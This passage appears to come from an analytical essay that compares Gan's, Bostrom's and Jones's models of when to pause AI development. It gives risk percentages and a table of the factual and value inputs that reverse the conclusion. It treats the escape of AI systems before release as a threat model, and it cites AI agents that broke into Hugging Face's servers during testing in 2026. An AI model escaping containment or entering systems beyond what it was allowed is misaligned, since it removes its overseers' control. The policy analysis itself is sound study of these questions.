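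Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, the best time is at the beginning, when a 12-month pause for safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Bostrom would develop the system quickly and pause once it is finished. He mostly assumes that a finished system is harmless until its makers launch it, whereas in Gan's model a system can escape as soon as it exists. By the end of full-speed development, the hazard in Gan's model is high enough that one more month at that level would carry a 70% risk. The agents that got into Hugging Face's servers in 2026 were still being tested, which is some evidence for Gan's assumption.

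Bostrom could answer that early research may be wasted, because what people learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan also tests this case, assuming that half of early safety knowledge becomes useless by the end and that research on the strongest models is three times as productive. Under these assumptions, the best time to pause moves to the tenth month, but waiting lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

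Gan doesn't say whether an 8% risk is low enough to accept. In Jones's second model, with γ set to 2, that risk is too high if AI will only make people richer, but easily low enough if AI will double their lifespans.

### The inputs that reverse the answer

Nobody can derive these numbers from a presumption for or against new technology, or from the precautionary principle. Some of them are value judgments, so well-informed people could disagree about them indefinitely. Several of the most important are facts that nobody has measured. Researchers could begin to measure how much a month of safety research achieves, for instance by checking whether methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

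| Input | How the answer changes | What kind of input it is |
|---|---|---|
| How much longer people would live | Bostrom's highest acceptable risk is 97% if they live 1,400 more years, and 33% if they live 60 | Fact about future medicine, not measured |
| How many people die while waiting | Waiting stops being worthwhile at a risk of 19% if 2.5% die each year, and at 6% if 0.76% do | Fact, measured |
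| Whether people not yet born count | The same stopping point falls to about 1% if they do | Value |
| How much less a later year of life counts | A 3% yearly discount cuts Bostrom's limit from 97% to 44% | Value |
| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | Jones's limit for growth alone is 35% if γ is just above 1, and 1.9% if it is 3 | Partly measured, but using it to gamble with everyone's lives is a value judgement |
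| How likely AI is to kill everyone | With research removing 10% of the risk a year, Bostrom's best wait is zero at 5% and nearly 14 years at 80% | Fact, not measured; estimates vary widely |
| How productive safety research is | No policy can keep both of Gan's promises below 57% of his assumed level, and one can above 69% | Fact, not measured |
| Whether danger comes with time or with each advance | Moving faster reduces the first kind and leaves the second unchanged | Fact, not measured |
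| Whether lessons from weak models apply to strong ones | If they do, an early pause is best; if they don't, a later one may be | Fact, not measured, though experiments could help |
| How far behind rivals are | A year's delay is affordable only if they need a year to catch up | Fact, roughly estimated |
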